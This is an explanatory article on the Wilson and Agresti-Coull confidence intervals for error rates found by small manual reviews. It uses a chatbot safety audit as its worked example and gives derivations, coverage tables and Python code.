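# Confidence intervals for error rates found by manual review: the Wilson and Agresti-Coull methods

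## Why a small audit needs an interval as well as a rate

A confidence interval for an error rate is a range of percentages, calculated from a sample of checked items, that indicates how far the true rate may lie from the rate in the sample. Two formulas for calculating it are the Wilson interval, published by Edwin B. Wilson in 1927, and the Agresti-Coull interval, published by Alan Agresti and Brent Coull in 1998. Both apply to any yes-or-no count, such as the number of defective parts in a shipment or faulty outputs from an AI system. To audit an AI system, a reviewer reads a few dozen outputs, counts the faulty ones, and uses that count to estimate the error rate among the thousands that nobody has read.

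The counts tend to be small because expert reading is expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, observe that specialised tests of language models often have only tens to hundreds of items per task, and mention a set of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label. Hand checks of outputs are often no larger. *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (2026) scored 900 responses automatically and checked a random 50 by hand. For *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, human raters judged 90 safety cases from the model Claude and found 3 failures.

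### An audit of 50 conversations

Suppose a company has records of 20,000 conversations between its chatbot and the public. Reviewers draw 50 at random and read each one for a particular safety failure, such as giving no crisis hotline number to a user who mentions suicide. They find the failure in 0, 1 or 2 conversations. The 20,000 conversations are the population, and the unknown share of them with the failure is the error rate (or failure rate, since this error concerns safety). The 50 conversations are the audit sample, where n is the number of conversations and x is the number with the failure. The observed rate is x divided by n, here 0%, 2% or 4%.

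An audit of 50 conversations can only produce observed rates in steps of two percentage points, so it cannot produce a rate of 1% even when that is the true rate. If 1% of conversations are faulty, each one drawn has a 99% chance of being sound, and the chance that all 50 are sound is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. About six in ten such audits would therefore give an observed rate of 0%, although 200 of the 20,000 conversations contain the failure.

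A single failure could turn up at any of the 50 places in the sample, so the chance of exactly one is 50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹, or 30.6%. Statisticians call a count of this kind binomial: the number of hits in a fixed number of independent draws, each with the same chance p of a hit. The general formula is

$$P(x) = \binom{n}{x}\,p^x(1-p)^{n-x}$$

where the bracketed term is the number of ways to place x failures among n conversations. (Strictly, the chances shift a little after each draw, because reviewers do not put a conversation back. With 50 out of 20,000 the effect is negligible.) For an audit of 50 the formula gives these chances:

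| True failure rate | Faulty conversations in 20,000 | 0 found | 1 found | 2 found | 3 or more found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 77.8% | 19.6% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 200 | 60.5% | 30.6% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 400 | 36.4% | 37.2% | 18.6% | 7.8% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 7.7% | 20.2% | 26.1% | 45.9% |

Even if the records contain a thousand bad conversations, one audit in thirteen finds none. An audit of 50 conversations is about as likely to find exactly one bad one when the true rate is 0.5% as when it is 5%, so an observed rate of 2% is not enough to distinguish between those two rates, even though one is ten times the other.

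In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose developer employs four of the paper's six authors. Clinicians read a random 600 of them, without seeing how the automated checks had labelled them, and found no conversation in which a user at risk of suicide or self-harm had gone without crisis resources. A separate search, in which a language model flagged conversations for clinicians to read, found three such cases among the same 20,000. The two results are consistent because each of the three cases had a 3% chance of being in the random 600, so the chance that the sample would miss all three was about 91%. Stamatis and colleagues accordingly gave an upper limit of 0.5% for the failure rate instead of reporting only the observed rate of zero.

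### Confidence intervals and coverage

*PresenceBench* reports that raters found 3 failures in 90, an observed rate of 3.33%, with a 95% interval of 0.69% to 9.43%. A true rate nearly three times the observed one would therefore still be compatible with the count.

The "95%" describes how a method performs over many samples. Jerzy Neyman introduced confidence intervals in 1934 and developed them further in 1937, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026). If the company repeated its audit many times, drawing a fresh 50 conversations each time and applying the same formula, the true rate would stay the same but the intervals would vary with the error count. The formula's coverage is the share of those intervals that include the true rate. Its nominal level is the share it aims for, usually 95%,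 and the actual coverage may differ.

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes how often intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate over very many studies. It does not mean that the range from 0.69% to 9.43% has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, a reading that Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) include in their list of 25 misinterpretations in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces the mistake to confusing what one knows before seeing the data with what one knows afterwards. Before drawing the sample, an auditor with a sound method can say that it has a 95% chance of producing an interval that includes the true rate. Once the interval has been calculated, the true rate either lies in it or does not, and the theory assigns no probability to that particular interval.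 To get one, the auditor would have to add a prior distribution, which is an assumption about which error rates were plausible before anybody looked at the data.

Very few people interpret a 95% interval correctly. In one of the 55 studies that Lytsy and colleagues reviewed, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about such an interval. About 2% rejected all six, and experience made no meaningful difference. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire's method, but in a Spanish replication roughly 50% to 80% of first-year students accepted each false statement.

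The 95% also depends on assumptions, as Greenland and colleagues stress. For the audit, these are that the reviewers drew the conversations at random, that a failure in one conversation does not make a failure in another more likely, and that the reviewers judged every conversation correctly. The textbook formula fails even in the calculations that follow, which take all three assumptions as true.

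### The Wald interval and its failures

That formula is the Wald interval:

$$\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The square root is the estimated standard error, roughly the typical distance between the observed rate and the true rate over repeated samples. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The formula therefore treats the observed rates from repeated audits as following a bell curve around the true rate, and estimates the curve's width from a single sample.

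The normal-approximation interval is easy to calculate and widely used. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) begins with it as the textbook definition but warns that it is erratic when the observed rate is high or low, particularly in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues cite several recent works on testing language models that recommend or use it.

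With 2 failures in 50, the observed rate is 0.04. Then 0.04 × 0.96 / 50 is 0.000768, its square root is 0.0277, and 1.96 times that is 0.054. The interval is 4% plus or minus 5.4 points, or about −1.4% to 9.4%, but a share of conversations can't be negative. With 1 failure, the interval is −1.9% to 5.9%. With none, the quantity under the square root is zero and the interval is 0% to 0%, which would mean there are no failures in the other 19,950 conversations. The formula would also give 0% to 0% for the 600 conversations in the Ash audit, even though the clinicians already knew about three failures.

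Bowyer and colleagues encountered both faults when they drew error bars for language models on a 20-question test of tool use. Some bars extended beyond the possible range, and others had zero width. They also give the condition for the overshoot, which at n = 50 is met when there are 1, 2 or 3 failures (an observed rate above zero and below about 7%).

The negative limit is the smaller problem, because an auditor can cut the interval off at zero without excluding any possible true rate. The zero width is more serious because it lowers the coverage. Suppose again that the true rate is 1%. The 60.5% of audits that find no failures all give the interval 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. Audits with 1 to 4 failures give intervals that include it. With 5 failures the interval starts at 1.7%, above the true rate, though that almost never happens. A method with a nominal level of 95% therefore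 includes the true rate in only about 39% of audits, which is the combined chance of finding 1 to 4 failures.

Coverage gets worse as the system gets safer. At a true error rate of 0.1%, the same calculation gives coverage of about 5%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta point out in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001) that for any fixed sample size, coverage falls towards zero as the true rate approaches 0 or 1.

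Reviewing more outputs helps less than one would expect. In an example from Brown and colleagues with a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs slowly as the sample grows, reaching 0.945 at n = 591, then drops to 0.792 at n = 592. One failure in 591 gives an interval that ends at 0.5006%, just above the true rate, while one failure in 592 gives an interval that ends at 0.4997%, just below it. About 15% of samples of this size contain exactly one failure, and at n = 592 their intervals all stop containing the true rate. Coverage recovers to 0.948 at n = 953, then falls to 0.852 at n = 954, when the intervals for samples with two failures also stop containing the true rate.

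The Wald interval's coverage can jump even when errors are not rare. With n = 100, its coverage is 0.952 at a true error rate of 10.6% and 0.911 at 10.7%. Some jumping is unavoidable for any ordinary interval based on whole-number counts, though other formulas can jump less.

Textbooks usually include a rule for when to trust the Wald interval. Brown and colleagues collected such rules from 11 popular texts and rejected all of them. One rule requires np and n(1 − p), the expected numbers of errors and non-errors, to be at least 5, or in some versions at least 10. An auditor cannot check this, because p is what the audit is meant to estimate. Meeting the condition also does not guarantee 95% coverage. With n = 40 and a true rate of 50%, both expected numbers are 20, but the coverage is 0.919. For large samples, Brown and colleagues prove that a threshold of 5 still allows coverage as low as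 0.875, and a threshold of 10 allows 0.926. An audit of 500 conversations with a true rate of 1% has exactly 5 expected errors, and the Wald interval covers the true rate in about 87% of such audits.

Another rule permits the formula at n ≥ 50 "unless p is very small". The audit of 50 just meets the sample size requirement, but nobody can check whether p is too small without already knowing the failure rate. Brown and colleagues call this rule "patently misleading".

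A third version uses the observed counts instead of the expected ones, so the auditor must have found at least 5 errors. They dismiss this version as useless even though it can be checked, because coverage is a property of the formula over all possible samples, and a condition on the one observed sample cannot guarantee it. The rule also fails more plainly in the running example, where reviewers who found 0, 1 or 2 failures would have to publish the observed rate without an interval. Other formulas give a usable interval at these counts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for small evaluations with yes-or-no outcomes.

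## How to calculate the Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals

The Wald interval has zero width when an auditor finds no failures, because its standard error is calculated from the observed rate. Wilson's method uses the standard error at the true rate instead. The true rate is unknown, so the auditor considers every possible rate and keeps those compatible with the number of failures found.

### Wilson's 1927 argument

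In a 1927 paper, Edwin Bidwell Wilson, a professor of vital statistics at Harvard, objected to the usual claim that the true rate has a certain chance of lying within a given number of standard errors of the observed rate. He replied that the chance of the true rate lying outside a given range "is either 0 or 1" (quoted in Hunsaker and Mac Lane, *Edwin Bidwell Wilson*, 1973). He asked instead how far an observed rate is likely to fall from a given true rate, which depends on the standard error at that true rate.

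Wilson's reasoning in 1927 was close to the idea of a confidence interval, seven years before Neyman introduced the term. Neyman suggested in 1952 that Wilson had already had the idea, but Wilson quoted the remark in 1964 and added, "I would make no such claim."

To see the method at work, suppose that reviewers find 1 failure in 50 conversations, an observed rate of 2%. Could the true rate be 10%? If it were, the observed rates from repeated audits would have a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50), or 4.24 percentage points. The observed 2% is 8 points below 10%, which is 1.89 standard errors. That is less than 1.96, so 10% belongs in the 95% interval. A true rate of 11% does not, because the observed rate is then 2.03 standard errors away. The same check works below the observed rate:

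| Possible true rate | Standard error at that rate (points) | Distance from the observed 2% (points) | Distance in standard errors | In the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.77 | 1.7 | 2.20 | no |
| 0.4% | 0.89 | 1.6 | 1.79 | yes |
| 2% | 1.98 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 10% | 4.24 | 8 | 1.89 | yes |
| 11% | 4.42 | 9 | 2.03 | no |

The interval therefore starts between 0.3% and 0.4% and ends between 10% and 11%. The Wald interval uses the standard error in the middle row, 1.98 percentage points, for every possible rate. With that standard error, 10% is more than four standard errors from the observed rate, so the Wald interval for 1 failure in 50 ends at 5.9%.

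Statisticians call this check a score test, and many papers and programs accordingly use the name "Wilson score interval".

### Solving for the limits

Algebra finds the exact limits without trying rates one by one. A rate p belongs in the interval if

$$\left|\frac{x}{n} - p\right| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Both sides are positive or zero, so squaring them does not change which rates qualify. With $\hat{p}$ for x/n, this gives

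$$(\hat{p} - p)^2 \le \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{n}$$

Multiplying by n, expanding the brackets and moving everything to the left gives a quadratic in p:

$$(n + z^2)\,p^2 - (2n\hat{p} + z^2)\,p + n\hat{p}^2 \le 0$$

The coefficient of p² is positive, so the curve is a parabola that opens upwards, and it is at or below zero only between its two roots. Those roots are the limits of the interval. The quadratic formula gives them as

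$$p = \frac{2n\hat{p} + z^2 \pm \sqrt{(2n\hat{p} + z^2)^2 - 4(n + z^2)\,n\hat{p}^2}}{2(n + z^2)}$$

Under the square root, the terms in $4n^2\hat{p}^2$ cancel and the rest simplifies to $z^2\,[4n\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + z^2]$. Dividing through by 2, and writing x for $n\hat{p}$ in the first term, leaves the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{n\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

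The first term is the centre and the second is the half-width. (Bowyer and colleagues print the same derivation, but one intermediate line omits the factor n, which returns in the next.)

For an audit of 50 items at 95% confidence, z² is 3.84, n + z² is 53.84, and z divided by n + z² is 0.0364. These values stay the same however many errors the reviewers find, so each interval takes only a few steps on a calculator.

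With 1 failure, the centre is (1 + 1.92) / 53.84, or 5.42%. The value under the square root is 50 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.96, or 1.94. Its square root is 1.393, and multiplying that by 0.0364 gives a half-width of 5.07 percentage points. The interval is 0.35% to 10.5%, which matches the table.

With 2 failures, the centre is 3.92 / 53.84, or 7.28%. The sum under the square root is 1.92 + 0.96 = 2.88, and its root is 1.697. The half-width is therefore 1.697 × 0.0364, or 6.18 percentage points, and the interval is 1.1% to 13.5%.

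With no failures, the centre is 1.92 / 53.84, or 3.57%. Only the 0.96 remains under the root, and the half-width is also 3.57 points. The interval is 0% to 7.1%, so as many as 1,400 of the company's 20,000 conversations could contain the failure, where the Wald interval allowed for none. The centre and half-width are always equal when x is zero, and the upper limit is then simply

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2}$$

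which at 95% is 3.84 / (n + 3.84).

The Wilson interval cannot extend below 0% or above 100%. For any p outside that range, p(1 − p) is negative, but the squared distance on the other side of the inequality cannot be negative, so p does not satisfy the inequality. Zero satisfies it only if the observed rate is zero. An auditor who has found even one failure therefore gets a lower limit above zero, which is correct because the true rate cannot be zero.

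### Why the centre is not the observed rate

The intervals above extend further above the observed rate than below it. For 1 failure in 50, the interval extends 8.5 points above the observed 2% and only about 1.6 points below it. This happens because the standard error grows as the possible true rate moves from 0% towards 50%, as the first table shows. A count of 1 in 50 could plausibly occur by chance at a true rate of 8% or 9%, where audit results vary a lot, but it would be surprising at 0.2%, where they vary little.

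Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, write the centre as a weighted average of the observed rate and one half:

$$w\,\hat{p} + (1 - w)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad\text{with}\qquad w = \frac{n}{n + z^2}$$

At n = 50, the observed rate has a weight of 92.9% and one half has a weight of 7.1%. With 1 failure, the weighted average is 0.929 × 2% + 0.071 × 50%, or 5.42% again. The weight on one half shrinks as the audit grows, falling to 0.4% at n = 1,000.

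The centre is also the rate that the auditor would observe after adding z² imaginary conversations to the sample, half of them faulty. At 95% confidence, this adds 1.92 faulty and 1.92 sound conversations, or about two of each. Agresti and Coull quote Wilson's 1927 remark that people who allow two standard errors when drawing an inference would use (x + 2) / (n + 4) as their estimate. They proposed calling it the "Wilson point estimator".

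For a rare fault, though, the centre of the interval is a poor estimate of the error rate. An audit that found 1 failure in 50 should report the observed 2% as the rate, not the centre of 5.4%, and 0.35% to 10.5% as the interval. Agresti and Coull note that one can use an interval without preferring its midpoint as the single-number estimate. By their formula, for n = 50, (x + 2) / (n + 4) has a smaller mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) than the observed rate only when the true rate is between roughly 21% and 79%. Most safety auditors would hope for a rate below 21%, where the observed rate is more accurate on this measure.

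### The Agresti-Coull interval

Agresti and Coull wanted statistics courses to teach Wilson's interval, but they expected many instructors to hesitate over its formula. They therefore looked for a change to the Wald interval that would bring it close to Wilson's and leave the familiar formula alone. Their solution was to keep Wilson's centre. In its general form, the method first adjusts the count and the sample size:

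$$\tilde{n} = n + z^2, \qquad \tilde{p} = \frac{x + z^2/2}{\tilde{n}}$$

and then applies the Wald formula to the adjusted numbers:

$$\tilde{p} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\tilde{p}(1-\tilde{p})}{\tilde{n}}}$$

The Agresti-Coull interval has a nonzero width even when x is zero, because $\tilde{p}$ is still above zero. With no failures in 50, $\tilde{p}$ is 0.0357 and $\tilde{n}$ is 53.84. The variance is 0.0357 × 0.9643 / 53.84 = 0.000639, so the standard error is 0.0253 and the margin is 1.96 times that, or 4.95 points. The interval is 3.57% plus or minus 4.95 points, or −1.4% to 8.5%.

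With 1 failure, $\tilde{p}$ is 0.0542, the half-width is 6.05 points, and the interval is −0.6% to 11.5%. With 2 failures, $\tilde{p}$ is 0.0728, the half-width is 6.94 points, and the interval is 0.3% to 14.2%. The auditor replaces the negative lower limits with zero, which gives these results for the running example:

| Failures in 50 | Observed rate | Shared centre | Wilson interval | Agresti-Coull interval |
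|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.57% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 8.5% |
| 1 | 2% | 5.42% | 0.35% to 10.5% | 0% to 11.5% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.28% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0.3% to 14.2% |

In the row for 1 failure, the Agresti-Coull interval includes a true rate of zero, even though the reviewers found a faulty conversation. This does not matter if the auditor only needs the upper limit, but a report that gives the whole interval should not suggest that the system might be free of the fault.

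Some audits count correct outputs instead of errors. If reviewers find all 50 outputs correct, x is 50, and the Wilson interval for the share of correct outputs is 92.9% to 100%. The Agresti-Coull interval would be 91.5% to 101.4%, so its upper limit is cut to 100%. An audit can report either accuracy or errors, because with both methods, subtracting the limits for one from 100% gives the limits for the other, whatever the count.

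#### The rounded version

In their 1998 paper, Agresti and Coull dealt with 95% intervals, for which z²/2 is 1.92. They rounded this to 2 and advised readers to "Add two successes and two failures and then use the Wald formula". A "success" here is whatever the reviewer is counting, so in an audit the rule adds two errors and two non-errors. The 1998 paper did not include the general formula above, which Brown and colleagues wrote out in 2001 for any confidence level and named the Agresti-Coull interval.

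At 95% confidence, the rounding makes little difference. For 0, 1 and 2 failures in 50, the rounded version gives upper limits of 8.7%, 11.7% and 14.4%, each about 0.2 points higher than the general formula gives. A person without software can calculate these limits from 2/54, 3/54 and 4/54.

The general and rounded versions differ more at confidence levels other than 95%, and the literature uses one name for both. *FRCI* (2026), which describes an R package for confidence intervals, defines the Agresti-Coull interval with z²/2 and n + z². *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) defines it with 2 and n + 4 at every level, but notes that its midpoint matches Wilson's only at 95%. At 99%, z is 2.576, so the general formula adds 3.3 errors and 3.3 non-errors. For no failures in 50, its upper limit is 13.9%, compared with 11.7% for Wilson. The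 rounded version adds only two errors and two non-errors, and its upper limit of 10.3% is below Wilson's. At 90%, the rounded version's upper limit is higher than the general formula's, at 7.9% compared with 6.1%. The general formula is the better choice for an auditor who wants any level except 95%, and a published "Agresti-Coull" interval at another level is hard to interpret without its formula.

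Both Agresti and Coull and the 2022 comparison mention a Bayesian reading of the rounded centre. It equals the average of the updated distribution for someone whose prior distribution for the rate was centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. Few auditors would choose that prior for a rare safety failure, but the added errors are only a device for placing the interval and do not represent anything known about the system.

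### Why the Agresti-Coull interval is never narrower

In every row of the results table, the Agresti-Coull interval extends beyond the Wilson interval at the upper end, and also at the lower end before negative limits are cut to zero. Brown and colleagues state that the Agresti-Coull interval is never shorter. Because the two intervals have the same centre, comparing their half-widths is enough to check this.

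The half-widths differ because the two methods average at different stages. The standard error depends on p(1 − p), which is 0 at a rate of 0%, rises to 0.25 at 50%, and falls back to 0 at 100%. Agresti and Coull show that Wilson's half-width uses a weighted average of p(1 − p) at the observed rate and at 50%, with the same weights as the centre. The Agresti-Coull interval averages the two rates first and then calculates p(1 − p) at the average. Because the graph of p(1 − p) is an arch, its height at the average of two rates is at least the average of its heights at those rates, so the Agresti-Coull half-width can't be smaller than Wilson's.

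The exact size of the difference takes a little more algebra. Write d for the distance of the observed rate from one half, $\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}$, so that $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$ is ¼ − d². Dividing Wilson's half-width by z/(n + z²) and squaring it gives

$$W = n\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + \frac{z^2}{4} = \frac{n + z^2}{4} - nd^2$$

The distance of the adjusted rate $\tilde{p}$ from one half is smaller than d by a factor of n/(n + z²). Treating the Agresti-Coull half-width in the same way therefore gives

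$$A = (n + z^2)\,\tilde{p}(1-\tilde{p}) = \frac{n + z^2}{4} - \frac{n^2d^2}{n + z^2}$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

$$A - W = nd^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{n + z^2}\right) = \frac{nz^2\left(\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2}{n + z^2}$$

No factor in this expression can be negative, which proves the claim. The gap is zero when the observed rate is exactly one half and largest when it is 0 or 1. (The gap between the half-widths themselves behaves in the same way, because A and W both shrink as the observed rate moves away from one half while the difference between them grows.)

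In an audit of 50, the half-widths are equal at 25 failures. They differ by 0.2 percentage points at 10 failures, 0.8 at 2, and 1.4 at none. The two methods therefore differ most when there are few or no failures, which are the most likely results of a safety audit. The relative difference persists in larger samples. With no failures, the Agresti-Coull upper limit is 19% higher than Wilson's in a sample of 50 and 21% higher in very large samples, although both limits are then tiny.

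The Agresti-Coull interval can be narrower than the Wald interval, even though it is never narrower than Wilson's. At 25 failures in 50, the Wilson and Agresti-Coull half-widths are both 13.4 points and the Wald half-width is 13.9. Agresti and Coull calculate that the Wilson interval is narrower than the Wald interval whenever the observed rate is between 15% and 85%, for any sample size and confidence level. They mention this to point out that being too short is not the Wald interval's only problem. It also has the wrong centre, since it extends equally far on both sides of the observed rate even when the plausible true rates lie mostly on one side.

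### Software

SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, can calculate the Wilson interval from version 1.7.0 onwards:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest

ci = binomtest(k=1, n=50).proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="wilson")
print(ci.low, ci.high)    # 0.0035 and 0.1050, after rounding
```

Here k is the number of failures. The `method` argument is needed to get the Wilson interval. According to the documentation for SciPy's *BinomTestResult.proportion_ci*, the default is "exact", which returns the Clopper-Pearson interval, a wider interval based on binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. An auditor who leaves the argument out may not notice, because with no failures in 50 both intervals end at 7.1%. With 1 failure the two intervals differ, and the default gives 0.05% to 10.6%. A third option, "wilsoncc", adds a continuity correction to Wilson's formula,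 which also changes the interval.

SciPy's source code uses the formula derived above, and also sets the lower limit to exactly 0 when k is 0 and the upper limit to exactly 1 when k equals n. Otherwise, rounding error could leave a value such as 0.0000000000000001 instead of 0.

SciPy's function has no option for the Agresti-Coull interval, but the general formula takes only a few lines:

```python
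from math import sqrt
from scipy.stats import norm

def agresti_coull(x, n, level=0.95):
    z = norm.ppf(0.5 + level / 2)
    n_adj = n + z**2
    p_adj = (x + z**2 / 2) / n_adj
    half = z * sqrt(p_adj * (1 - p_adj) / n_adj)
    return max(0.0, p_adj - half), min(1.0, p_adj + half)

print(agresti_coull(1, 50))    # 0.0 and 0.1147, after rounding
```

The last line of the function limits the interval to the range from 0 to 1. The Python library statsmodels also computes both intervals with its function `proportion_confint`, using the method names "wilson" and "agresti_coull", and it limits the Agresti-Coull interval to the same range. If an auditor finds no failures and doesn't name a method, the function uses its default, "normal" (the Wald interval), and returns 0% to 0%. For R users, *FRCI* lists two packages that include the Agresti-Coull interval, binom and DescTools.

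## How the two intervals perform when errors are rare, and which to choose

If 1% of a chatbot's conversations contain a failure, the Wilson interval from an audit of 50 conversations includes that true rate about 91% of the time, and the Agresti-Coull interval includes it about 98.6% of the time. Both are designed to include it 95% of the time. The Agresti-Coull interval includes the true rate more often because it is wider, so the choice depends on how much extra width an auditor would accept to avoid missing the true rate, and on which kind of miss would do harm.

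### Why coverage jumps as the true rate changes

An audit of 50 conversations can find 0 to 50 failures, so each method can produce only 51 different intervals. A method's coverage at a given true rate is the probability of getting a count whose interval includes that rate.

At a true rate of 1%, the chances of finding 0, 1 and 2 failures are 60.5%, 30.6% and 7.6%. The Wilson intervals for 0 failures (0% to 7.1%) and 1 failure (0.35% to 10.5%) include 1%, but the interval for 2 failures starts at 1.10%, and the intervals for higher counts start higher still. Wilson's coverage is therefore 60.5% plus 30.6%, or 91.1%. The Agresti-Coull interval for 2 failures starts at 0.34%, so it includes 1%, but the interval for 3 failures starts at 1.44%. Agresti-Coull's coverage is therefore 98.6%, the chance of finding at most 2 failures, and it differs from Wilson's only because of the audits that find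 exactly 2.

Now let the true rate rise a little. At 1.10%, Wilson's coverage is 89.5%. At 1.11%, the interval for 2 failures includes the true rate, and coverage jumps to 98.2%. The two rates differ by two faulty conversations in 20,000. As the true rate changes, the chance of each count changes smoothly, but coverage gains or loses the entire chance of a count whenever the true rate crosses one of that count's limits. The same calculation at other rates gives:

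| True failure rate | Counts whose Wilson interval includes it | Wilson coverage | Counts whose Agresti-Coull interval includes it | Agresti-Coull coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 95.1% | 0 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 0.35% | 0 | 83.9% | 0 to 2 | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 0 to 1 | 97.4% | 0 to 2 | 99.8% |
| 1% | 0 to 1 | 91.1% | 0 to 2 | 98.6% |
| 2% | 0 to 2 | 92.2% | 0 to 3 | 98.2% |
| 5% | 0 to 5 | 96.2% | 0 to 5 | 96.2% |

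In an audit of 50, the Agresti-Coull interval's coverage is above 95% at every true rate up to 5%. The Wilson interval's coverage is sometimes above 95% and sometimes below, and its low points get closer to 95% as errors become more common: 83.8% just below a true rate of 0.354%, 89.5% just below 1.10%, 91.6% just below 2.06%, and 92.8% just below 3.15%. These four rates are the lower limits of the Wilson intervals for 1, 2, 3 and 4 errors.

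### Wilson's worst dip

The deepest of these dips occurs at every sample size. Brown and colleagues show that in large samples, Wilson's 95% interval has a coverage of only 0.838 when the true error rate is 0.1765/n. For n = 50, that rate is 0.353%, or about 71 faulty conversations in the company's 20,000.

Both numbers follow from the inequality that defines the Wilson interval. With one error found, the observed rate is 1/n. Write the possible true rate as λ/n, where λ is the number of errors that an audit would find on average. The rate belongs in the interval if

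$$\left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{\lambda}{n}\right)^2 \le \frac{z^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{n}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{n}\right)$$

Multiplying by n² leaves (1 − λ)² on the left and z²λ(1 − λ/n) on the right. In a large sample the last bracket is practically 1, so the limits solve

$$\lambda^2 - (2 + z^2)\lambda + 1 = 0$$

For z = 1.96 the smaller root is 0.1765, so the lower limit for one error is about 0.1765/n. If the true rate is just below that limit, any audit that finds an error produces an interval entirely above the true rate, and only audits that find no errors produce intervals that contain it. An audit at that rate finds about 0.1765 errors on average, so the chance of finding none is about e^(−0.1765), or 83.8%.

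In a larger audit, the dip in coverage remains but moves to a lower error rate. With 500 conversations, it occurs at a true error rate of 0.035%, or 7 in 20,000. The dip also remains at a higher confidence level. The 99% Wilson interval covers the true rate 88.9% of the time when that rate is 0.1174/n, where n is the number of conversations reviewed.

For a safety audit, whether an interval misses too high or too low matters as much as how often it misses. Suppose that 0.2% of conversations are faulty and reviewers find one faulty conversation in a sample of 50. The Wilson interval then runs from 0.35% to 10.5%, which is entirely above the true rate and makes the system look less safe than it is. With 50 conversations, the Wilson upper limit is never below 7.1%, its value when no failures are found, so if the true rate is below 7.1%, the interval can miss only by being too high.

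The overstatement can still do harm. A developer might be held responsible for a minimum failure rate that is higher than the system's true rate. A researcher who uses the lower limit to prove that a fault's rate exceeds some threshold could also be wrong more often than the nominal confidence level implies.

### A lower limit that removes the dip

Brown and colleagues give a correction that replaces Wilson's lower limit when the count is very small and leaves everything else alone. For x errors, the new lower limit is λ/n, where λ solves

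$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1 + \lambda + \dots + \frac{\lambda^{x-1}}{(x-1)!}\right) = 0.95$$

The left side is the chance of finding fewer than x errors when an audit would find λ on average. It comes from the Poisson distribution, which closely matches the binomial when errors are rare and the sample is not tiny. For one error, the equation is e^(−λ) = 0.95, so λ is 0.051. If the true rate were as low as 0.051/n, an audit would have a 5% chance of finding any errors. The correction can let the lower limit miss 5% of the time, instead of the usual 2.5%, because the upper limit does not miss at such low rates.

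The values of λ for one, two and three errors at 95% confidence are 0.051, 0.355 and 0.818, and dividing them by n is all the arithmetic an auditor needs. Brown and colleagues suggest correcting the first two limits in samples below 50, and the first three in samples of 51 to about 100 or more. (Their rule skips n = 50 itself. The figures here correct three.) For an audit of 50, the lower limits are:

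| Failures in 50 | Wilson | Modified Wilson | Agresti-Coull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35% | 0.10% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.10% | 0.71% | 0.34% |
| 3 | 2.06% | 1.64% | 1.44% |

With the correction, coverage at a true rate of 0.35% rises from 83.9% to 98.7%, and at 1% it rises from 91.1% to 98.6%, the same as for the Agresti-Coull interval. The upper limits stay at Wilson's values, which are lower than Agresti-Coull's. Coverage still dips at higher true rates, though less deeply. For example, it falls to 92.8% just below 3.15%, because the correction doesn't change the lower limit for four failures. If errors are common and correct outputs are rare, the same correction applies to the upper limit, using the number of correct outputs as the count.

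Few people seem likely to object to the corrected numbers, but the procedure is ad hoc, as its inventors admitted. Agresti and Coull wrote in a published comment that other corrections might work equally well, and that exceptions to a formula distract students. Brown and colleagues replied that they felt "somewhat ambivalent" about their boundary corrections. They thought the correction to Wilson's interval was easier to defend, because it replaces a normal approximation with a Poisson one where the Poisson is clearly more accurate.

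### What the extra width buys

Choosing between the methods requires comparing width as well as coverage, since an interval from 0% to 100% always includes the true rate. At a true rate of 1%, the Wilson intervals from repeated audits of 50 items are 8.5 percentage points wide on average. The Agresti-Coull intervals average 9.9 points, even after the auditor replaces negative lower limits with zero. They are about 16% wider than the Wilson intervals, but their coverage is 98.6% instead of 91.1%.

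Brown and colleagues compared the intervals over the whole range of true rates and found that Wilson's coverage stays acceptably close to the nominal level when the true rate is not near 0% or 100%. In large samples, it never falls below about 92% at true rates where the audit would find at least one error on average, or below 93.6% where it would find at least five. The corresponding figures for the Wald interval are 86.0% and 87.0%. Averaged over all true rates, Wilson's coverage is very close to 95% and Agresti-Coull's is slightly above 95%.

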